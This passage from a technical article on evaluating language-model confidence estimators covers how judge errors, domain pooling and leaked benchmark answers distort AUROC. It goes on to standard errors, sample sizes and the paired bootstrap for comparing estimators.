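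Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge rejects 120 of the correct answers because they are wordy and makes no other mistakes, so 88% of its labels are correct. Two confidence estimators each give every answer either a high or a low score. One is sensitive to length and gives all 120 wordy answers a low score, while the other ignores length.

| | Length-sensitive estimator | Length-neutral estimator |
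|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a high score | 420 of 600 | 450 of 600 |
| Wrong answers with a high score | 120 of 400 | 100 of 400 |
| True AUROC | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Accepted answers with a high score | 420 of 480 | 360 of 480 |
| Rejected answers with a high score | 120 of 520 | 190 of 520 |
| Measured AUROC | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The worse estimator now leads by 0.13.

Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in real evaluations, with eight estimators, four models, four question sets and seven judges. Two of the estimators only counted the answer's tokens or characters. These counts were competitive with serious methods under overlap and embedding judges but ranked last under the language-model judges. The relative positions of sequence probability, length-normalised probability and probes also changed sharply with the judge. Because probes are trained on a judge's labels, a probe may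 learn that judge's mistakes and then score well when the same judge grades the test.

Model judges showed the least length bias, and Santilli and colleagues recommend them where possible. They also warn that if the same model grades the answers and helps produce the confidence score, its mistakes could appear in both and inflate AUROC.

### How far a poor judge changes the ranking

Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on confidence in generated text, published between 2020 and March 2026 in the main archive of computational linguistics. About 60% used AUROC. In 61 papers, an automated judge decided which answers were correct, and only 14 of these (23%) compared its decisions with people's. The 61 include seven papers whose judge Ilia and Aziz couldn't identify.

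Ilia and Aziz then measured how a poor judge affects a comparison of estimators. Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered 100 questions from TriviaQA, 100 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA and 100 ambiguous ones, giving 12 settings. A person graded every answer. A second person also graded two of the settings, and agreement was high on trivia (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect) and lower on ambiguous questions (0.75). Ilia and Aziz ranked seven estimators by AUROC using the human grades, then again using each automated judge's grades. They classed a judge as good if its F1 against the human grades was above 0.7 and poor if it was below 0.3.

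Under good judges, the truly best estimator had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3. Under poor judges, its average rank was between 4.4 and 6.4 in nine of the 12 settings. Some decline was inevitable, because an estimator in first place can only fall, and 100 answers are too few to identify the best of seven reliably. But a random ordering would give an average rank of 4, so the poor judges ranked the best estimator lower than chance would in those nine settings. In the other three, the best estimator was a token score, and it stayed at or near the top.

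The changes in AUROC were just as large. Under human labels, P(True) was the best estimator for Llama-3.1-8B on ambiguous questions, with an AUROC of 0.79, but poor judges reduced this to 0.42 on average. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, poor judges raised the AUROC of the worst estimator, the entropy of the sampled answers, from 0.67 to 0.96. This is probably because strict string comparison accepts only short, bare answers, which are also the ones that repeated sampling reproduces word for word. Even good judges lowered the AUROC of verbalised confidence from 0.92 to 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA.

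A judge's overall agreement with people isn't enough to show that it is safe to use. Among judges with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking of estimators much better than others. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1 had about the same F1 as the two model judges, but its mistakes seemed to lower the measured performance of verbalised confidence more than theirs did. For sequence probability, the mistakes of one model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, seemed to do more harm than those of ROUGE-L. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether a judge gives the same ranking of estimators as human labels.

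### Averaging over judges

Researchers can make a confidence estimator rank higher by choosing which judge decides whether answers are correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the judge that made each estimator look best and counted how often the estimator reached the top three. When they instead averaged over several model judges, the score based on the least likely token reached the top three in 12.5% of cases, and answer length, used as a score on its own, did so in 31%. With the most favorable judge, these figures rose to 50% and 56%.

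Their remedy is to grade the answers with several combinations of judge model and prompt, compute an AUROC for each set of labels, and average the AUROCs, rather than take a majority vote on each label and compute a single AUROC. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many reported differences between estimators. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for a certain writing style.

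For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues used unit tests for code and the benchmark's own checker for text that had to meet stated constraints. They also used the constrained texts to test the model judges, most of which failed to reproduce the true ranking of estimators. An acceptable text could differ completely in content from the reference, and only the largest judge models, with an adapted prompt, handled such cases correctly.

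### Questions with several acceptable answers

A reference answer can also be incomplete. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, the model gives each half the time, and the benchmark lists only one. Self-consistency is then about 0.5, and the judge rejects half of the samples although all of them are correct. These mistaken rejections coincide with low confidence, so they can make self-consistency look better at finding errors than it is.

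Adding the missing answers corrects the labels but not the confidence score. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Certainty* that current uncertainty estimators work well on unambiguous questions but are close to random on ambiguous ones. To test this, they built two question sets that record how probable each acceptable answer is, which an ordinary reference list leaves out.

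*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller decline with a more controlled design. It used 539 questions, each written in three versions. The first has a single answer. The second accepts any of several answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out information the model needs. Across five models, all 16 estimators did worse on the version with several answers than on the version with one. The PRR of verbalised confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26, and that of sequence probability fell from 0.58 to 0.42, where 0 is random. The sizes of the declines in the two studies are hard to compare because the questions differed and Goloburda and colleagues measured PRR instead of AUROC.

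The version with missing information needed its own correctness rule. Goloburda and colleagues counted a request for clarification as correct and any specific answer as wrong. A judge that only compared replies with a reference would mark a guess as correct whenever it happened to match the reference.

### Why specialist text is harder to judge

Specialist text makes several of these problems worse at once.

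- **Synonyms:** "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words, so their overlap is 0.
- **Units:** "0.5 g" and "500 mg" are the same dose and also have no overlap. "500 µg" and "500 mg" have an F1 of 0.5, although one is a thousand times the other.
- **Partial answers:** if the reference is "isoniazid and rifampicin", the answer "isoniazid" has an F1 of 0.5. It passes a cut-off of 0.3 even though it leaves out one of two drugs.
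- **Disputed references:** a clinical guideline may have changed since someone wrote the reference, or a higher court may have overturned the ruling it cites.

Santilli and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that rare words may both make a model less confident and make an overlap judge more likely to reject a right answer. If so, the judge's errors would correlate with the model's confidence, as they did when length affected both, and specialist vocabulary would make those errors more common.

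How well model judges agree with people on trivia is weak evidence of how well they agree with doctors or lawyers. Santilli and colleagues asked fluent English speakers to decide only whether each answer matched the reference, ignoring their own knowledge. A pharmacist following that instruction would have to accept an outdated dose if the reference contained it. Experts should be allowed to reject the reference, and the evaluator should record how often they do.

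### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, it is possible to correct the model's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of the answers, the estimated true accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

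If a judge has sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$ of 0.9 and accepts 86% of answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.86 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 95%. The evaluator estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from human labels, which adds uncertainty. With human labels for 100 right and 100 wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an uncertainty of about ±5 percentage points when this judge grades a model that is right 60% of the time. The correction remains valid if the share of right answers changes between the labelled sample and the test set, but not if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes. Moving from trivia to clinical notes could easily change both rates.

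The AUROC formula can be inverted in the same way:

$$A = 0.5 + \frac{A_{\text{measured}} - 0.5}{P + N - 1}.$$

For the model that was right 95% of the time, $P + N - 1$ is 0.32, so the inversion recovers the true value of 0.80 but triples the sampling error. The inversion also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to confidence. That assumption fails in the example with wordy answers, where the inversion would raise the length-sensitive estimator's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.92, further from the true 0.70.

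### Checking the judge in each domain

The evaluator therefore needs human labels from every target domain to compare with both the confidence scores and the judge's verdicts.

1. Write the correctness rule before grading. It should cover units, rounding, partial answers, refusals and requests for clarification.
2. Draw a random sample of answers from each domain and have people with the relevant expertise grade them without seeing the confidence scores or the judge's verdicts. Two people should grade at least part of the sample, so that the report can state how often they agree. Ilia and Aziz found that even a small number of labels was enough to tell good judges from bad ones in their settings.
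3. For each estimator, calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. In the example with wordy answers, the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 overall. For the length-neutral estimator it is 0.80 in both groups, but for the length-sensitive one it is 1.00 among high-confidence answers and 0.33 among low-confidence ones. A gap like this means that the judge favours the estimator.
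4. Rank the estimators by AUROC under the human labels. With 200 labelled answers, an AUROC near 0.80 is uncertain by about 0.06 either way, so the sample can expose a badly distorted ranking but cannot separate close competitors.
5. Recompute the ranking on the full test set under a second judge, preferably from a different model family and not the model that produced the confidence scores. If the leading estimator changes, the evaluation has not identified a winner. Answer length makes a useful extra entry in both rankings, because a high AUROC for length under only one of the judges points to length bias.

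If the judge fails these checks in one domain, the evaluator can adapt the judge's prompt or correctness rule and test it again on newly labelled answers. If it still fails, the evaluator should compute the AUROC for that domain from the human labels alone, even though the confidence interval will be wider.

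## Building a test set: mixed domains, leaked answers and simple baselines

Even with reliable correctness labels, AUROC depends on which answers the evaluator pools. Suppose a test set contains 100 answers from each of two domains. In domain A, every answer has a confidence of 0.9 and 90 are right. In domain B, every answer has a confidence of 0.6 and 30 are right. The AUROC is 0.50 within each domain because all the scores tie, but it is 0.81 over all 200 answers.

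The test set has 120 right and 80 wrong answers, which make 9,600 pairs.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 900 | tie |
| B | B | 2,100 | tie |
| A | B | 6,300 | right answer ranks higher |
| B | A | 300 | right answer ranks lower |

With half credit for ties, this gives (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600 = 0.81. More than two thirds of the pairs compare answers from different domains, and in nearly all of those the right answer comes from the easier domain. In general, let $A_{de}$ be the chance that a random right answer from domain $d$ outranks a random wrong answer from domain $e$. Then

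$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{d}\sum_{e} \frac{n_d^+\, n_e^-}{n^+\, n^-}\, A_{de},$$

where $n_d^+$ and $n_e^-$ count the right and wrong answers in each domain, and $n^+$ and $n^-$ count them overall. The terms with $d = e$ contain the AUROCs within each domain.

Pooling can also lower AUROC. If every answer in domain B had a confidence of 0.95, the pooled AUROC would be 0.19. The pooled AUROC also depends on how many answers come from each domain. With the original scores but 180 answers from A and 20 from B, it would be 0.70.

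### A rule that uses only the task type

This effect explains much of a published result on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that six language models wrote from source texts. Human annotators marked every claim that the source did not support, and a response with any such claim counts as wrong. The models answered everyday questions, summarised news and described businesses from structured data. They made far more errors on the business descriptions than on the other two tasks.

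*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors of such errors with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The leading detector, ReDeEP, combines internal measurements of how much the model attends to the source text and how strongly its stored knowledge alters the output. The AUROCs for responses by Llama-2-7B are given below, with counts of wrong responses inferred from the published precision figures.

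| Task | Wrong responses | Task-type rule | ReDeEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 of 150 | 0.500 | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Question answering | 52 of 150 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| News summaries | 51 of 150 | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All three | 226 of 450 | 0.712 | 0.733 | 0.795 |

The rule flags 123 of the 226 wrong responses and 27 of the 224 right ones, which is enough for an AUROC of 0.712. Some 73% of the pairs compare responses from different tasks. On the remaining pairs, ReDeEP's average AUROC is 0.55, so it must reach about 0.80 on the pairs that cross tasks to get 0.733 overall. The rule gets 0.79 on those. ReDeEP's advantage over knowing the task is therefore small in both kinds of comparison. (Its 0.395 on business descriptions is uncertain by more than 0.1 either way, because only 27 of those responses were right.)

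On responses by Llama-2-13B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.809 and ReDeEP 0.818, but within individual tasks ReDeEP's AUROC was only 0.534 to 0.668. Any method that reads activations could use the same shortcut. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer to recognise the business-description task, whose prompts contain specially formatted data. The probe made no ranking errors on the test set. They don't blame RAGTruth itself, whose creators reported results for each task.

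### What the transfer test adds

Dubanowska and colleagues applied a probe trained on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.514, close to guessing. A probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.448 on RAGTruth.

The fall from 0.795 overstates the effect of changing the training data, because that figure benefits from pooling three tasks and SQuAD has only one. A probe trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.686 there, so 0.17 is a fairer estimate of the loss. That is still nearly all of the SQuAD-trained probe's margin over chance (0.5). ReDeEP scored 0.516 on SQuAD whether its settings were tuned on RAGTruth or on SQuAD, so its ranking there was not useful even without the shift.

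The labels changed along with the text. People graded RAGTruth, but a 70-billion-parameter model graded the SQuAD answers against references. Because both changed at once, the test doesn't show how much each contributed to this probe's failure.

### The case for pooling

A deployed system often applies one confidence threshold to a mixture of requests. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, therefore argue that evaluating each task separately is not enough. Accuracy on a mixture is the weighted mean of the per-task accuracies, so an evaluator can calculate it for any mix. AUROC on a mixture can't be calculated from per-task AUROCs, because it also compares correct answers from one task with wrong answers from another.

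They tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on function calling, in which a model turns a request into calls to software functions. The four tasks differed in how many functions were available and how many calls the request needed. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models.

| Score | Each task separately | All four combined |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.71 to 0.77 | 0.76 |
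| Length-normalised token score | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Output length alone | 0.49 to 0.58 | 0.61 |

Within each task, the first two scores differ by at most 0.02. On the combined set they differ by 0.05, and the length-normalised score does worse than on any single task. Output length probably explains this. Requests that need several calls produce longer outputs and seem to cause more errors. Accuracy was just under 92% on the simplest task and 79% on the one that combined both difficulties. Longer outputs have a lower total probability, which helps to rank answers across tasks, and normalising by length removes this benefit. The same pattern would explain why length alone does better on the combined set than on any single task.

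AUROC needs both right and wrong answers, so it can include a set of requests that a model always gets wrong only if they are pooled with others. Ye and colleagues added requests that none of the available functions could satisfy, so every call a model made was wrong. When these calls were pooled with the other four tasks, the probability of the whole output had an AUROC of 0.78.

Within-domain AUROC measures how well confidence scores separate errors from correct answers in one domain. An evaluator needs it to tell whether an estimator detects errors at all, and whether it detects them equally well in a new domain. Pooled AUROC measures how well a single ranking separates errors from correct answers in a particular mixture of domains. As with separate recalibration maps, the ranking behind the 0.81 in the opening example helps only a reviewer whose queue mixes the two domains.

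A report therefore needs both figures, and it should state the mix of tasks behind the pooled one. RAGTruth's test set has equal numbers of examples from its three tasks by design. A company that mostly summarises news would get a different pooled AUROC from the same detector.

### When the benchmark supplies the answers

The way a benchmark presents its answers can also make errors easy to find. In some designs, the evaluator gives the model a right or wrong answer from the benchmark, instead of having it answer the question, and reads its activations as it processes the text.

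*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used this design with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HaluEval, a set of questions with paired right and wrong answers, linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.997. Self-consistency and another method based on repeated sampling did not exceed 0.541 on any of four benchmarks.

The result of that comparison was almost inevitable because the sampling methods used only the question, so they gave its right and wrong answers essentially the same score. If each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, the expected AUROC is 0.5, however well the method measures the model's uncertainty. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and expects sampling to do better when models write their own answers.

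It is less clear what the probes detected. The wording of the supplied answers might reveal whether they are correct, and the experiment has no text-only baseline to test this. A shallow cue is more plausible because, on HaluEval, a simple measure of how widely the model spread its attention reached an AUROC of up to 0.941 in the first block of the network, before most of the processing. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer, but word overlap between the answer and the passage could produce the same pattern.

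### The PARALLAX comparison

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for such cues on a larger scale, with 22 detection methods, 12 models and six benchmarks, four of which put the answer text in the prompt. As a control, they measured how similar the answer texts were in vocabulary, without using a language model. This control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal benchmark, 0.71 on the medical benchmark MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

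The most direct evidence of a leak comes from DRIFT, the paper's own probe, which reads how activations change between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval with supplied answers, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The model's answers also needed new correctness labels, so the two tests differed in both their answers and how those answers were labelled.

The similarity control is weaker evidence than it seems from its score of 0.98, because it uses the reference answer, which no deployed detector has. A right answer copied from the reference will resemble it more than a wrong answer does. Also, the published formula compares the wrong answer with the reference, which gives one number per question and cannot by itself separate the two answers. A better control would be a small classifier trained on the words of the question and answer, without access to the reference. If it also scored close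 to 0.98, the wording alone would be enough to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Other results are hard to explain by leakage alone. SAPLMA, the end-of-answer probe, scored 0.54 on HaluEval in PARALLAX, while Aiersilan reports at least 0.997 for much the same method. The prompts and models differed, but a leak in the benchmark should have raised both scores. PARALLAX is also inconsistent about DRIFT on MedHallu, reporting an AUROC of 0.55 in its main results and 0.89 in a later check.

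### Is RAGTruth really unsolved?

RAGTruth is one of two benchmarks that Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as free of leaked answers. They call it an unsolved problem for detectors that use activations and report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their main table includes two scores outside that range, 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 came from a probe that uses how much activations vary across ten sampled answers, and it would be a large success if confirmed.

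Several features of the test make the low scores hard to generalise:

- **Models:** only one, Llama-3.3-70B, ran all 22 methods. The other 11 ran four methods on two benchmarks, and RAGTruth was not one of them.
- **Test size:** the sample had 500 responses, of which a fifth were for testing. With about 100 responses, a useless detector would score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62 in 95% of tests. The published intervals on other benchmarks are narrow enough to suggest that the scores cover all the data, but even with 500 responses the range would be about 0.45 to 0.55.
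- **Training size:** that left about 400 responses to train DRIFT, which has 49,164 input values for this model.
- **Authorship:** RAGTruth's human labels describe responses by six older models. Llama-3.3-70B wrote none of them, so methods that sample its answers do not measure confidence in the labelled response.

The mix of domains may also matter. The paper describes its sample as news and question answering. If that sample excluded the business descriptions, it lacked the contrast that raised other detectors' pooled scores.

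In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) got much better results on the same benchmark. They ran the source text, question and finished response through a separate model, without having it generate any text, and trained a logistic regression on its activations. Four such probes, trained on 15,090 labelled responses and tested on 2,700, had pooled AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Within individual tasks, their AUROCs were 0.861 to 0.880 on business descriptions, 0.858 to 0.870 on question answering and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries.

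Pooling the three tasks still raised the best probe's AUROC, from a within-task average of 0.859 to 0.894, but even the lower figure is far above chance. These probes also did much better within tasks than the linear probe in the earlier comparison, which reached 0.638 to 0.690. One reason may be that Rathmayr and colleagues averaged activations over the whole response, which beat reading a single position by at least 0.07 in their own tests. They also trained on responses from all six models. Activations can therefore reveal some of the errors in RAGTruth's responses, at least with enough labelled examples from RAGTruth itself.

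### Fixing the source and the targets

A test of distribution shift checks whether such results hold on other data. The report should specify the source and target exactly, including the language model, the prompt, the judge and the share of correct answers for each, because a description like "from general to medical text" gives none of these details.

Every choice should be made on source data, even for methods with no trained weights. For example, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.501 on Dolly when its settings were tuned on RAGTruth, another set of responses based on supplied texts, and 0.622 when they were tuned on Dolly itself. Reporting only 0.622 would have hidden the effect of the shift.

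Another of these choices is whether a high score should count as a sign of a right or a wrong answer. In PARALLAX, the probe based on variation between samples had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, because the model repeated popular myths with little variation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu note that reversing the score would give 0.73. But knowing to reverse it would require labels from TruthfulQA, so a system tuned on other data would get 0.27.

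Choosing settings by the pooled source score can favour those that encode the task type well. This may have happened when Dubanowska and colleagues carried the layer with the best pooled RAGTruth score over to SQuAD, even though they chose it using only source data. The mean AUROC within source tasks would be a safer criterion.

Rathmayr and colleagues tuned some settings on their test data, on which they had scored about 944 configurations. To estimate the effect, they repeatedly chose the best of 84 combinations on one random half of the data and tested it on the other. This kind of selection inflated AUROC by only 0.002, but both halves came from the same benchmark. The results for ReDeEP on Dolly show that tuning on a different target can make a difference of 0.12.

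Performance at a fixed threshold needs to be reported separately from AUROC, for example when software that finds company names in financial news is then used on tweets. At the default threshold of 0.5, the best grounding probe had an F1 of 0.763 for finding wrong responses over the whole test set. On responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which were wrong, F1 was about 0.40, although AUROC was still above 0.81. Some of the fall in F1 occurs simply because precision drops when errors are rarer, but users of the system would still experience it.

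### Several targets at increasing distance

With a single target, an evaluator can't tell whether a change in performance comes from the size of the shift or from the peculiarities of that target. It is better to change one thing first, such as the model that wrote the answers, and then move on to a new benchmark, a new task and finally a specialist field. Rathmayr and colleagues report results for the first few of these steps.

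| Target | Main change from the training data | AUROC over four probes |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth test set | new responses only | 0.879 to 0.894 |
| RAGTruth, one response-writing model left out of training | unfamiliar writer | at most about 0.02 lower |
| HaluEval question answering | new benchmark | 0.837 to 0.943 |
| HaluEval summaries | new benchmark | 0.643 to 0.704 |
| HaluEval dialogue | new benchmark and new task | 0.682 to 0.804 |

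These figures show that probes can transfer, but the scores don't fall steadily with distance from the training data. Summaries had the lowest scores even though they were a familiar task. Three of the four probes did better on HaluEval questions than on RAGTruth's, which may mean that HaluEval's wrong answers are easier to spot. Given the text-similarity control's results on HaluEval, this transfer result needs a text-only baseline before it can be credited to the activations.

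Each target also needs a reference estimator trained on that target's own data. Without the reference score of 0.686 for SQuAD, readers could not tell how much of the RAGTruth probe's low score came from transfer and how much from linear probes doing only moderately well on SQuAD. The reference estimator needs separate labelled answers for training, and its settings must not influence the transferred estimator.

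### Checking for overlap

The distance between source and target may be smaller than their names suggest. Three kinds of overlap need checking.

The first is shared questions or passages within one benchmark. RAGTruth pairs each source text with responses from all six models, so holding out one model's responses still leaves the same source texts in the training data. When Rathmayr and colleagues repeated the test with no evaluation prompts in the training data, AUROC changed by only 0.003 on average, so the overlap had little effect here. It could have a larger effect when a dataset pairs right and wrong answers to the same question. The simplest protection is to put everything from one question or document on the same side of the split.

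Different benchmarks can also draw on the same sources. RAGTruth takes its questions from the search benchmark MS MARCO, its business data from Yelp and some of its news from CNN and the Daily Mail, so a target set built from any of these might repeat RAGTruth's passages. Searching both sets for long identical strings of words finds exact copies, and comparing embeddings can find close paraphrases.

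Overlap with the language model's own training text is the hardest to rule out. Rathmayr and colleagues used four models to read RAGTruth's responses, all released after the dataset became public, and they acknowledge that its contents may have been in the training data. A model that has memorised a target dataset's answers will be both more accurate and more confident on it, which can make a shift look milder than it would be on new documents. It is useful to add questions about documents written after the model's training data ends, matched as closely as possible in topic and difficulty. If confidence scores perform clearly worse on the new questions, memorisation may have inflated the results on the older ones.

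### Baselines for every target

The last part of the design is a set of simple baseline scores that show how high an AUROC an evaluator could get without measuring confidence.

| Baseline | What it uses | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Task type or domain | the source of the question | 0.712 pooled on RAGTruth responses by Llama-2-7B, 0.50 within tasks |
| Length | the number of tokens or words | 0.664 pooled on RAGTruth, 0.48 to 0.71 within tasks |
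| Text alone | the words of the question and answer | no direct result; similarity to the reference gave 0.98 on HaluEval |

For the domain baseline, the evaluator gives every answer its domain's accuracy as a confidence score and computes the pooled AUROC. This baseline may use target labels, because it is meant to show what AUROC an estimator could reach from differences between domains alone. The length and text baselines should follow the same source-only rule as the estimators they are compared with.

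An estimator can beat the length baseline and still rely on length. Rathmayr and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by length and compared right and wrong responses only within each group. Their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its ranking. The same method works for any other suspected shortcut that is measurable, such as word overlap between an answer and its source text.

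Deliberately changing the test text can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to measure. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing whether detectors' outputs are consistent with basic logic, and cite earlier work in which negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. They also recommend an ordinary linear probe as a baseline for more elaborate detectors. On RAGTruth responses by Llama-2-7B, that probe outperformed ReDeEP within each of the three tasks.

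## Counting errors and testing differences between estimators

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the size of the smaller class, which for a strong model is usually the wrong answers. ReDeEP's score on business descriptions is uncertain because the smaller class, in this case the right responses, had 27 examples.

For each wrong answer, AUROC takes the share of right answers that have higher confidence scores, then averages these shares. With 20 wrong answers, it is a mean of 20 shares, however many right answers the test set contains.

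### The standard error of one AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the most widely used formula. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_p$ answers in the positive class and $n_n$ in the negative class,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_p - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_n - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_p\, n_n}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both outrank a random negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random positive outranks two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate both from the AUROC $A$ alone, using $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

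Suppose a model gives 230 right and 20 wrong answers, and its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.75. Then $Q_1$ is 0.600 and $Q_2$ is 0.643, and the standard error computed from them depends on which class the evaluator calls positive.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as positives | 0.065 | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Right answers as positives | 0.047 | 0.66 to 0.84 | 0.19 |
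| Symmetric formula | 0.057 | 0.64 to 0.86 | 0.22 |

The AUROC itself is the same either way. The discrepancy comes from the approximations for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, which assume that the scores in each class are exponentially distributed. Under that assumption, an AUROC of 0.75 implies that the positive class's scores are three times as spread out as the negative class's. If the 20 wrong answers are the widely spread class, their individual shares vary more, and so does the mean. The two calculations agree when the classes are the same size, as they nearly were in Hanley and McNeil's own example of 109 brain scans.

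The symmetric formula in the last row, which *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) takes from Newcombe, gives a variance exactly halfway between the other two. Under this formula, ten times as many right answers would reduce the standard error only from 0.057 to 0.055, while doubling the wrong answers to 40 would reduce it to 0.042. Even a very large test set can therefore give an imprecise AUROC if one class is rare. *Resolving power* (2023) calculates an interval of 0.59 to 0.71 around an AUROC of 0.65 for 10,000 cases of which 1% are positive.

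### Intervals from the scores themselves

DeLong's method avoids the exponential assumption by measuring the spread in the data. For each wrong answer, it takes the share of right answers that outrank it, and for each right answer, the share of wrong answers that it outranks. With $S_-^2$ and $S_+^2$ as the sample variances of these two sets of shares,

$$\text{Var}(A) = \frac{S_-^2}{n_-} + \frac{S_+^2}{n_+}.$$

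On the ten invented answers, the shares for the wrong answers are 0.25, 0.67, 0.75 and 1, with a variance of 0.097. The variance for the right answers is 0.085. The estimated variance of the AUROC is therefore 0.097/4 + 0.085/6, or 0.039, and its standard error is 0.20. Swapping the positive and negative classes doesn't change the standard error. Ties need no correction, because each share already gives them half credit. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) warns that Hanley and McNeil's variance formula is appropriate only when there are no ties between the classes, which makes it unsuitable for most verbalised confidence scores.

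Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.28 to 1.05 for the ten answers, although AUROC cannot exceed 1. A common remedy is to build the interval on the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$, where the standard error is $\text{SE}/(A(1-A))$, and convert the endpoints back to AUROC, which gives 0.26 to 0.92. Such care matters most when the sample is small and the AUROC is high. In simulations with 40 subjects and a true AUROC of 0.9, *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* found that three standard types of 95% interval contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time.

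A bootstrap interval also works directly from the scores. The evaluator draws many new test sets from the original one, computes the AUROC of each, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The interval can be lopsided if the data are, and it cannot go above 1. The method also adapts easily to other metrics and to grouped answers. Neither method can make up for a shortage of errors, though. If a test set has only five wrong answers, every bootstrap sample draws its wrong answers from those five.

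### How many wrong answers a comparison needs

A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases in each class. At an AUROC of 0.75, the symmetric formula gives an interval 0.14 wide for 100 wrong and 100 right answers, and 0.10 wide for 100 wrong and 1,150 right answers. Grolleau and colleagues recommend an interval no wider than 0.10 for evaluating a single model.

Comparing two estimators requires a different calculation. Let $\delta$ be the difference in AUROC to detect, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two measured AUROCs over repeated samples of questions. The correlation is high when both estimators tend to rank the same answers badly. For an 80% chance of finding the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of wrong answers needed is about

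$$n_- = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2v\,(1-\rho)}{\delta^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of one AUROC multiplied by the number of wrong answers. For an AUROC near 0.75 and a model that is right 92% of the time, as in the example, $v$ is about 0.064. The table gives the number of wrong answers, with the total number of answers in brackets.

| Correlation between the AUROCs | To detect 0.05 | To detect 0.03 |
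|---|---|---|
| 0, a separate test set for each estimator | 400 (5,000) in each set | 1,120 (14,000) in each set |
| 0.5, same answers | 200 (2,500) | 560 (7,000) |
| 0.8, same answers | 80 (1,000) | 220 (2,800) |

These numbers could be about 30% higher or lower, depending on which class has the more widely spread scores. They are also much larger than most specialist test sets. With 20 wrong answers and a correlation of 0.8, a difference must be about 0.10 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

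Grolleau and colleagues stress that the expected difference between two AUROCs is not enough to set a sample size, because the required size also depends heavily on the correlation. They suggest simulating the study from a small pilot set that has labels and both scores. The evaluator samples pilot rows with replacement to build a test set of the planned size, then runs DeLong's paired test on it. After many repetitions, the share of significant results estimates the power. This estimate is also unreliable if the pilot set contains few errors.

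### The paired bootstrap, step by step

When two estimators score the same answers, the test should use that fact.

1. Make a table with one row per answer, containing the correctness label and both confidence scores.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement. Keep each row's label and scores together.
3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and record their difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 2,000 times.
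5. Sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

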